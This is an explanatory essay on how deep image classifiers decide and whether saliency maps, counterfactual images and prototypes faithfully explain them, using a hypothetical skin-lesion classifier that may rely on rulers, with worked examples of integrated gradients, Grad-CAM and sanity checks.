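# Do Generated Images and Prototypes Explain Why a Deep Classifier Decides as It Does?

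## How does a deep classifier decide, and why is its reason hard to see?

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns an input, here usually an image, to one of several classes. Hospitals use such networks to look for tumours in scans, and phones use them to recognise faces. The network outputs a label with a score, but no reason. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have tried to supply the reason with pictures. Some methods colour the parts of the input that mattered most. Others synthesise a new image that scores highly for a class, edit the input until the label changes, or show example patches that the network compares with the input. Researchers still disagree about how far any of these pictures reflects what the output depends on.

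A hypothetical classifier sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Its developers trained it on photographs from one clinic, where a ruler often lies beside a malignant lesion but seldom beside a benign one. In practice, clinicians do place an adhesive ruler next to a lesion to record its size, as Attia and Mukherjee explain in *CAMEO* (2026), and they measure the lesions that worry them. When the classifier calls a lesion malignant, it may be responding to the lesion's ragged border, the ruler, or both.

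### From pixels to a label

The photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. At 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) for their melanoma classifiers, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, the list has 196,608 entries. The first layer slides small grids of weights, its filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, for instance an edge between dark and light. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers to the field, write the work of one layer as

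$$A^{\ell} = \mathrm{maxpool}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\ell-1} * K^{\ell} + b^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $A^{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $K^{\ell}$ holds the filters, $b^{\ell}$ holds constants that the layer adds, and the star stands for the sliding multiplication. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and maxpool keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each layer does this to the previous layer's output, so later layers respond to combinations of simpler patterns over larger areas. Other networks, such as transformers, do different arithmetic inside each layer but go through the same stages.

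After the last of these layers the photograph has become a latent vector $z$, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. The space of all such vectors is the network's latent space. Two photographs with nearly the same latent vector get nearly the same scores, however different they look to a person. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's networks divide at this point into a feature extractor, which produces the vector, and a classification head, a single layer that turns the vector into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits:

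$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

A final formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the lesion photograph gets a logit of 2.0 for malignant and 0.5 for benign, the softmax gives about 82% and 18%. These percentages depend only on the difference of 1.5 between the logits, so adding the same amount to both logits does not change them. The formula does not guarantee that 82 in 100 lesions with this score are malignant.

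### Why the weights are not a reason

Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight and every intermediate number. In the last step, the lead of 1.5 is exactly the sum of 1,000 terms, one for each component of the latent vector, plus a constant, so an engineer could report that component 412 contributed 0.7 of it. But component 412 has no label, and it may be high for ragged edges, for evenly spaced dark lines, for both, or for something that nobody has a word for. A recognisable feature also need not sit in one component. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) repeats the criticism that networks often encode a concept in a group of neurons.

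Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and they say nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. They think that understanding requires a compact description. For example, noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Image recognition seems to have no such summary. Engineers who shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of natural photographs, cannot readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks are no easier to understand.

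Others are more hopeful. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) grants that a satisfying description may not exist for every network, but argues that it should be possible to find some description shorter than the full list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that one may be found. For the lesion classifier, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a doctor only needs to know whether this output would have been different without the ruler. That question can have a short answer even if the whole network has no short description.

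A person who acts on a network's recommendation needs to know the reason for it because she is accountable for the decision. Ras and colleagues ask how she can justify following the recommendation without a satisfactory account of what led to it. Developers also need to know the reason, because they cannot repair a fault they have not located. Schneider and Vlachos add a legal motive, the "right to explanation" they find in European data protection law.

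### Border, ruler or both

A high test score does not show which rule a classifier uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Test pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been classifying by position.

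The same thing can happen with lesions. Suppose that 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones have a ragged border, that rulers appear in exactly the same proportions, and that within each class the two occur independently. Suppose also that half of the test photographs show malignant lesions. Three simple rules then have these accuracies:

| Call the lesion malignant if there is | Same clinic | Clinic without rulers | Clinic with a ruler beside every lesion |
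|---|---|---|---|
| a ragged border | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| a ruler | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| either one | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The rules are equally accurate in the original clinic. Testing in a clinic without rulers reveals the flaw in the pure ruler rule but not in the mixed one, which fails in any clinic where staff measure everything.

Training can lead a network to rely on the ruler. Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct logit is $p - 1$, so a photograph pushes that logit up with a strength of 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.1 when $p$ is 90%. If the ruler is easier to learn than the border, the network soon gives the correct class a high probability on most photographs from the ruler alone, which leaves little pressure to learn the border.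 Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) describe this mechanism in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* and add that the network then overfits to the few examples on which the shortcut does not help.

Real networks also weigh features by degree, whereas the rules in the table are all or nothing. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted an artificial artefact into some of one class's skin images and trained networks on the result. How much the networks relied on the artefact depended on how the researchers set up the insertion.

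Someone who already suspects that a ruler affects the classifier's decision can test this directly by adding one to the image and seeing what changes. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, did this with a commercial classifier and 130 lesions. Four of their six scale bars cut the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared from 87.9% to 43.9% or less. But this test requires knowing which feature to suspect, and some are less obvious than a ruler. Attia and Mukherjee list one such feature, the dark ring that a skin microscope leaves in the corners of an image. Its shape differs between devices, so it can reveal which clinic took the photograph. Pictures that explain a classifier would be most useful for revealing features that nobody had thought to test.

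### Changes that nobody can see

People cannot see some of the patterns that affect a classifier's decision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives it a different label. Formally, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ such that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, but the class with the highest logit differs between $x$ and $x + \delta$.

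Such changes are possible because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose that moving one value by one step out of 255, in the direction that favours benign, lowers the lead of malignant over benign by 0.00001. The effects of tiny changes roughly add up, so moving all 196,608 values by one step lowers the lead by almost 2. The lead was only 1.5, so the classifier now outputs benign for a photograph that looks the same as before. One calculation of the gradient (the slope of the logits with respect to every pixel value) gives the attacker the right direction for every value.

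Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples, which are images edited slightly to change their label, as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, since the edits alter highly predictive patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial examples are also a problem for explaining a label by editing the image, because a doctor who compares one with the original learns nothing from it, even though the label has changed.

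### Models of what images look like

The lesion classifier is a discriminative model: it estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$. A generative model captures what the images themselves look like, either $p(x)$ for images in general or $p(x \mid y)$ for images of one class. Bayes' rule turns the latter into a classifier:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

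Li and colleagues built classifiers this way and argue that a generative model cannot rely on the ruler alone, because its training objective covers the whole photograph, including the border. One of their tests used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with very few blond men. Networks trained on it to detect blond hair tend to use gender as a cue. In the group with the worst results, a standard discriminative classifier was right 50.5% of the time and the generative one 69.4%. A discriminative classifier with rebalanced training data reached 68.9%, though the generative approach led by much more on some other datasets.

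Most deep classifiers are discriminative, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that discriminative training does not teach a network what a realistic example looks like. Producing a realistic new image from such a classifier therefore usually requires a separate generative model. There are four common designs for doing this.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Changing the vector before decoding it produces an edited image, which is often somewhat blurry.

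In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random vectors into images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The generator's images tend to be sharper than an autoencoder's but can contain artefacts of their own.

An invertible network uses only layers that can run backwards exactly, so each image corresponds to one latent vector of the same size and the network loses no information. Researchers can therefore calculate the probability density that the model assigns to an image, and turn any change in the vector into a specific change in the image.

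A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to its training images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing noise over many steps. It can also edit a photograph by adding some noise to it and starting from there.

Each of these models has a latent space or internal representation separate from the classifier's. Schneider and Vlachos warn that a viewer who does not know this may blame the classifier for a distortion the auxiliary model introduced.

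### Four kinds of picture

For the lesion classifier, the pictures would show the following, provided that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the output in fact depends on:

- A saliency map is a heatmap over the photograph, bright along the border if the border raised the malignant score and bright on the ruler if the ruler did.
- A synthesised class image is one that an optimisation procedure has built to give "malignant" a high logit, and it might fill up with ragged brown edges or with the tick marks of a ruler.
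- A counterfactual image is a version of the same photograph, close to the original, that the classifier calls benign, perhaps with the border smoothed or the ruler gone.
- A prototype is a latent vector that the network has learned and compares with its input; developers usually display it as a training patch, here a piece of ragged border or a piece of ruler.

Saliency maps, synthesised class images and counterfactual images are normally post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a classifier that wasn't designed to provide them. This works on classifiers already in use, but the explanation comes from a separate calculation from the one that produced the label, so it can differ from how the classifier actually decided. Attia and Mukherjee add that an explanation after training can document a bias but cannot remove it.

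Prototypes belong to networks with explanation built into their design, a group that Ras and colleagues call intrinsic methods. A prototype network uses similarity to its stored vectors to calculate the logits. Schneider and Vlachos note that this design constrains the architecture and can make the classifier perform worse. The network also remains partly opaque because it compares latent vectors, so a patch of ragged border on the doctor's screen may have matched the photograph in some property that she cannot see in either.

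## What must an explanation do to say why a decision was made?

A doctor who asks why the classifier called a lesion malignant may want to know which parts of the photograph mattered, what change to the photograph would have altered the label, what computation inside the network produced the label, or why training led the network to that computation. A picture can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

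### Four questions in one "why"

In the lesion photograph described earlier, malignant led benign by 1.5 logits. Suppose that the ragged border contributed 1.2 of this, the ruler 1.0 and everything else −0.7, and that these effects add up. An accurate heatmap would then be bright on the border and nearly as bright on the ruler. The doctor could see from it which parts mattered, but not what the label would have been without the ruler. Without the ruler, the lead falls to 0.5 and the label stays malignant, with a softmax probability of 62%. Without the border, the lead falls to 0.3 and the label is still malignant, at 57%. The label changes to benign only if both are removed, which brings the lead down to −0.7.

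An edited photograph with a smooth border and no ruler, labelled benign, would show her one edit that changes the classifier's decision. But she couldn't tell from it how much each feature had contributed to the original decision, or whether both had to be changed.

Neither the heatmap nor the edited photograph shows how the network computes its decision. One network might detect the ruler by its evenly spaced dark marks and another by its straight white edge. Both could produce the same heatmap and the same edited photograph, yet classify a lesion next to a strip of white plaster differently. An engineer has to examine the layers or test more images to tell the two networks apart.

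Why training led a classifier to use a particular feature is a separate question. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells a well-known case of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. A heatmap of important image regions showed that it was using the snow in the background. It had learned to do this because snow happened to appear with wolves in its training data, which a heatmap of one photograph can't show. Likewise, explaining why the lesion classifier relies on rulers requires knowing that the clinic's staff measured the lesions that worried them.

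### Why this and not that

Most causes of an event are useless as explanations of it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that people accept different causes as explanations partly because they are asking different questions of the form "why this rather than that?" He calls the "that" the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If the foil is instead another country that had the same drought but no famine, the drought doesn't explain the difference, but India's failure to store food might.

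The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to explain a contrast, we should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil, the alternative that did not happen. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet this condition but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton proposes that the explanation must cite a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. He admits that this is too simple, since real cases usually differ in several ways.

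For the lesion classifier, the foil can be another photograph. If two photographs both contain a ruler and only one gets the label malignant, the ruler can't explain why the labels differ, even if it raised the malignant score in both. The foil can also be another class for the same photograph. In the notation used earlier, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$s_k - s_j = (w_k - w_j)\cdot z + (b_k - b_j)$$

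Suppose the developers split "malignant" into two cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and the clinic measured both with rulers. A component of $z$ that responds to rulers may then have the same weight for both cancers. It would cancel out of the difference between the melanoma and carcinoma logits, but not the difference between the melanoma and benign logits. A heatmap of the melanoma logit alone would highlight the ruler whichever class melanoma was compared with. On the contrastive account, a picture must therefore have a stated foil and show what separates the chosen class from it.

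Lipton also thinks that the comparison case is often a substitute. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would prefer to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't make that comparison with a patient, but an engineer can delete the ruler from a photograph and run the classifier on it again.

It is harder to answer the reverse question of what in the photograph would have been different if the label had been benign. Lipton calls such questions backward counterfactuals, because they go from effect to cause, and agrees with Lewis that they tend to be more indeterminate than forward ones. For example, if a runner had not won a race, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand. Similarly, many different edits to the photograph would make the label benign. A counterfactual image shows one of them, and the designer of the method decides which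 kind.

### What would happen under a change

Woodward (1997) holds that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have varied if the conditions had varied, so it can answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. In Fleisher's summary of the accompanying idea of causation, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if a surgical change to $X$ produces a specific change in $Y$ across a variety of circumstances. This surgical change, called an intervention, must not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.

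A picture has to show more to meet this requirement than to provide a contrast. The doctor should be able to tell from it how the classifier would respond to several changes, including those that don't change the label. In the example above, deleting the ruler lowers the malignant probability from 82% to 62%, which she would want to know even though the label stays the same. She can't read that drop from the colours on a heatmap unless someone has tied them to amounts.

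The edit must also change only the feature being tested. If an engineer paints a grey box over the ruler, the score could change because the ruler is gone or because the box was added. A single photograph is also not enough to establish a pattern, so Winkler and colleagues added their scale bars to many lesion images.

### Explanations that are partly false

Every explanation of a deep network leaves out nearly all of the computation, and many misdescribe the rest. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. It covers parts of the photograph with grey in many combinations and runs the classifier on each version. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving the most influence to versions close to the original. The parts with large weights become the explanation. But the network doesn't compute a weighted sum of image parts, and its output sometimes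 differs from the one LIME's sum gives.

Critics conclude that such methods offer a rationalisation. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". He restates the objection as an argument: the explanation computes a different function from the network and is imperfectly faithful to it, so it probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises, since nobody would need the network if a simple model matched it perfectly. He denies that the conclusion follows, because by the same reasoning much of science would probably give no significant understanding either.

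The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but people still learn something about gases from the law. To explain why vampire bats share blood, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Fleisher says that such deliberate falsehoods, known as idealisations, can help in three ways. They can make a model simple enough to grasp, signal that a quantity makes no difference by setting it to zero, and remove real influences from view so that the one of interest stands out. He thinks that LIME uses idealisations in all three ways.

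The last two of these benefits come from opposite kinds of omission. The gas law ignores the forces between molecules because they hardly matter where the law works, while the bat model ignores chance in reproduction because it matters enough to hide the effect of sharing. If LIME greys out the ruler, the doctor can't tell which kind of omission this is. Fleisher himself notes that the features LIME treats as unimportant may be unimportant only for images close to the original, and that a large enough change to them could alter the output. Physicists know fairly well where the gas law fails, but users of a heatmap rarely have comparable knowledge of its limits.

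Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle. He concedes that different methods often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may be rare at present. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise replies to critics that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. These critics include Rudin, who wants people to stop using black-box models in high-stakes cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes a traditional view on which only true explanations give understanding, and intermediate views that allow some false information. It finds no consensus on which view suits AI.

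We can judge the lesion case even if they never agree. A picture can simplify a great deal and still help the doctor if it is right about the ruler, which is what she asked about. Fleisher sets a similar condition for explanations given to people who are owed a justification. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her income must actually have driven the decision.

### Faithful and plausible

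*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020 between plausibility, which is whether people are satisfied with an explanation, and faithfulness, which is whether it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. If a classifier relied on a ruler in a photo of a skin lesion, a heatmap that highlights the lesion's border would not be faithful, but it would seem right to a dermatologist because she looks at the border too. She might dismiss a faithful heatmap, which would highlight the ruler, as a malfunction. Asking people whether they like an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility.

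The same paper tests faithfulness by intervening on the images given to eight vision-language models, which answer questions about the images and write out their reasons. The researchers used an image editor to erase one object, such as a backpack, from each picture and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. They then checked whether the written reasons mentioned the object. Some explanations left out an object whose removal had changed the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned one whose removal had hardly mattered. To deal with the grey-box problem, the researchers also ran pictures through the editor without erasing anything. This changed the probabilities less than erasing an object did, so the editor's own traces don't account for the whole effect.

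Their finer measure of the shift adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities and halves the total, so a move from 82% and 18% to 62% and 38% counts as 0.20. A cruder measure records a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. Many models got nearly perfect scores on it, which can happen simply because few answers change. It would also have missed the effect of the ruler in the lesion photograph. The explanations here were sentences, but the test also works for a heatmap, where one can erase a bright region and a dark one and see which changes the output.

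### Which pixels are enough?

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for one kind of answer. Let $N(x)$ be the classifier's label for image $x$, and let $S$ be a set of pixels. The image $x_S$ keeps the pixels in $S$ and sets all the others to a fixed masking value, while $x_{\setminus S}$ masks $S$ and keeps the rest.

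- $S$ is a minimal sufficient set if $N(x_S) = N(x)$ and no smaller set inside $S$ also does this.
- $S$ is a complete set if $N(x_S) = N(x)$ and $N(x_{\setminus S}) \neq N(x)$, and no smaller set inside $S$ meets both conditions.

A set of pixels is sufficient if those pixels are enough to keep the classifier's label. A sufficient set is complete if masking it changes the label.

In a simple example, an image has three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The border pixel is 0.2, the ruler pixel 1.0 and the skin pixel 0.6. The classifier labels the image malignant if the border pixel is at least 0.3 darker than the skin pixel or the ruler pixel is at least 0.8. Both conditions hold here.

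Masked pixels are set to 0.6, the skin tone. If only the border pixel stays visible, the image is (0.2, 0.6, 0.6) and the label is still malignant, so {border} is sufficient. If only the ruler stays visible, the image is (0.6, 1.0, 0.6) and the label is also malignant, so {ruler} is sufficient too. Neither set is complete, because the label stays malignant when only one of them is masked. Masking both makes all three pixels 0.6 and changes the label to benign, so the complete set is {border, ruler}.

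A method that displayed a single minimal sufficient set could show the doctor only the border. It would fully meet the definition, but she would believe that the ruler played no part.

The answer also depends on the masking value, even though the image and the classifier stay the same:

| Masking value | Minimal sufficient sets | Complete set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (skin tone) | {border}, {ruler} | {border, ruler} |
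| 0 (black) | {skin}, {ruler} | {skin, ruler} |
| 1 (white) | the empty set | none |

A black mask makes a hidden border pixel even darker than the real border. Any visible skin then produces the contrast that the classifier detects, so healthy skin is identified as a reason for the diagnosis. Under a white mask, a hidden ruler pixel still looks like a ruler. The label stays malignant however much of the photograph is masked, so no pixel is needed to keep it.

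ReX, the tool that Kelly and colleagues use, typically masks with a value of 0. The skin tone works better in this toy case because it resembles what would be there without the ruler, but other kinds of images would need different values. Classifiers are also seldom trained on photographs that are blank except for one patch, so we may learn little from their responses about how they handle ordinary photographs.

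Kelly and colleagues find these sets less useful for negative results, such as "no tumour", which depend on something being absent, and use counterfactual images for them instead. The same problem arises with the toy classifier, which calls a blank skin-toned image benign. With that image as the mask, the empty set is sufficient for every benign lesion.

### When two criteria disagree

The two conditions for a complete set have graded versions, which researchers use to score explanations that cite part of an input. Sufficiency measures how much of the class score remains when only the cited part is kept. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the score is lost when the cited part is deleted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, though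 both seem to be reasonable measures of faithfulness.

Their proof uses an input with four features and a score of 20. Three explanations each pick out a different pair of features as the most important:

| Cited pair | Score with only the pair kept (high is good) | Score with the pair removed (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

Sufficiency ranks the pair of features 2 and 3 first, while comprehensiveness ranks 3 and 4 first. Both rank the pair 1 and 2 last. But the explanation that chose features 1 and 2 gave the four features importance values of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and removing each feature alone lowers the score by exactly these amounts. That explanation therefore ranks first, with no error, on another criterion that rewards correct predictions of such drops. The criteria can disagree because the features interact, so the effect of removing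 two together is not the sum of their separate effects.

Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs given to the model. The assessment is the rule for deciding which responses support the explanation. The aggregation combines the results into a single number, for example by averaging. They describe eight existing criteria in these terms and conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how people interpret an explanation. A highlighted region could mean that the output depends on the region, or that the region is enough to produce the output. The highlighting doesn't show which meaning is intended, so whoever chooses a criterion has to justify it by how people will use the explanation.

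They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to people whose credit applications they refuse. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But the applicant could lower her score by 4 by fixing either her credit history or her credit use, whereas fixing one of the listed factors would lower it by 3 at most. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

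Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. When two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one has no effect, so neither gets credit. The border and ruler in the three-pixel image are an example.

Shanklin and colleagues hold that the criteria share one idea of accuracy and differ only in how they specify it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their framework includes only criteria that compare a model's scores on different inputs. They acknowledge that someone else might call an explanation faithful only if the network's internal computation runs through it. That disagreement is deeper, and choosing different comparisons wouldn't resolve it. Their practical advice still holds. A doctor who asks whether the ruler affected the diagnosis needs a criterion that removes the ruler, and a high sufficiency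 score for the border doesn't answer her question.

### Three tests for a picture

The most direct test of an explanation is to change only the feature it highlights and see whether the output changes. If a heatmap highlights the ruler, an engineer can replace the ruler with skin, leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, and compare the scores. Removing one feature may not change the output if another can substitute for it, so she should also remove the highlighted features together. If removing them separately or together never changes the output, the explanation has not identified what the output depends on.

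An engineer can also keep the photograph and change the classifier. She might retrain it on photographs without rulers, or replace its weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same after such a large change, it can't be based on what the original classifier had learned. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change with the classifier and still be wrong about both versions.

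The remaining test is whether people can use the explanations to predict what the classifier will do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for treating understanding as a set of human abilities, and such prediction is one of them. Researchers can show doctors some of the classifier's decisions with the explanatory pictures, then give them a new photograph of a smooth-bordered lesion beside a ruler and ask which label the classifier will choose. They need a comparison group that saw the same decisions without the pictures. They also need photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because a doctor can predict a correct label just by diagnosing the lesion herself.

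## Do saliency maps show why an image was classified as it was?

A saliency map depends on a definition of importance, and researchers have proposed many. Three influential ones are the input gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They can assign different importance to the same ruler in the same photograph because they measure different things.

### The input gradient

The input gradient consists of the same slopes that an attacker calculates to make an adversarial example. For class $k$ and pixel value $i$,

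$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial s_k(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Software calculates the slopes by working backwards from the logit through the layers. It often displays only their size, so a pixel is bright if changing it slightly would raise or lower the malignant logit.

The doctor, though, wants to know about a large change, the removal of the ruler. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the gradient can miss it, using a network with a single input:

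$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Let $x$ be how clearly a ruler shows in the image, with 0 for no ruler. The classifier's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives the ruler no importance, yet removing the ruler would lower the output from 1 to 0. The output has saturated, meaning the evidence from the ruler is so strong that a little more or less of it makes no difference.

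### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy starts from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of any evidence. For images they suggest a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline to the photograph and accumulates the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

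Here $F$ is the class score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example, with baseline 0, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second:

$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

The ruler's score now equals the full change from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(2) = 1$. With many pixels, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice the method replaces the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

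The result depends on the baseline. If a pixel has the same value in the photograph and the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0, so the pixel's score is 0 however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the black tick marks on a ruler would therefore score 0.

Other reasonable methods also satisfy completeness but divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution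 Method* (2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and it proposes other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

Integrating gradients does not fully solve saturation either. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports that parts of the line from the baseline to the image can contribute heavily to the map even where the output barely changes. This can happen because the slopes for individual pixels are large there but cancel when added together. A variant that discards those parts was more faithful on ImageNet classifiers.

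### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, the kind with sliding filters. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, one per filter, and each grid records where in the photograph its filter's pattern occurs. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of grid $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ the number of positions in a grid and $s_c$ the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM first calculates a weight for each grid and then adds the weighted grids:

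$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Each grid's weight is the average slope of the logit with respect to the values in that grid. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, and software stretches the resulting coarse map over the photograph. In ResNet-50, a common network, the last grids have 8 by 8 positions for a 256-by-256 photograph, so each position covers a block 32 pixels wide.

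A sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies this map by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The short version of *Grad-CAM*, subtitled "Why did you say that?", reports user studies in which Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions.

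### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the test described earlier that keeps the photograph and changes the classifier. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

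In a second test, they trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomized, which seems to conflict with the user studies. The two results may be compatible, since Adebayo and colleagues note that a map can depend on a network's architecture even if it doesn't depend on the weights.

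The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking took account of whether each score was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The bird survives because integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which with a black baseline is the photograph itself. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirm that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Convolution has a similar effect. In a one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analyse, the slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. This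 pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even with a random filter. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

### How much does a failed check show?

Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier paper from Adebayo's group, attributed the similarity between maps from trained and randomized networks to how the maps were displayed. Taking absolute values hides changes of sign, and rescaling each map hides that the scores sum to nearly zero once the weights are random. This is a fair defence of the scores, but a user looking at an unsigned heatmap can still see the pictured object even when the weights are random.

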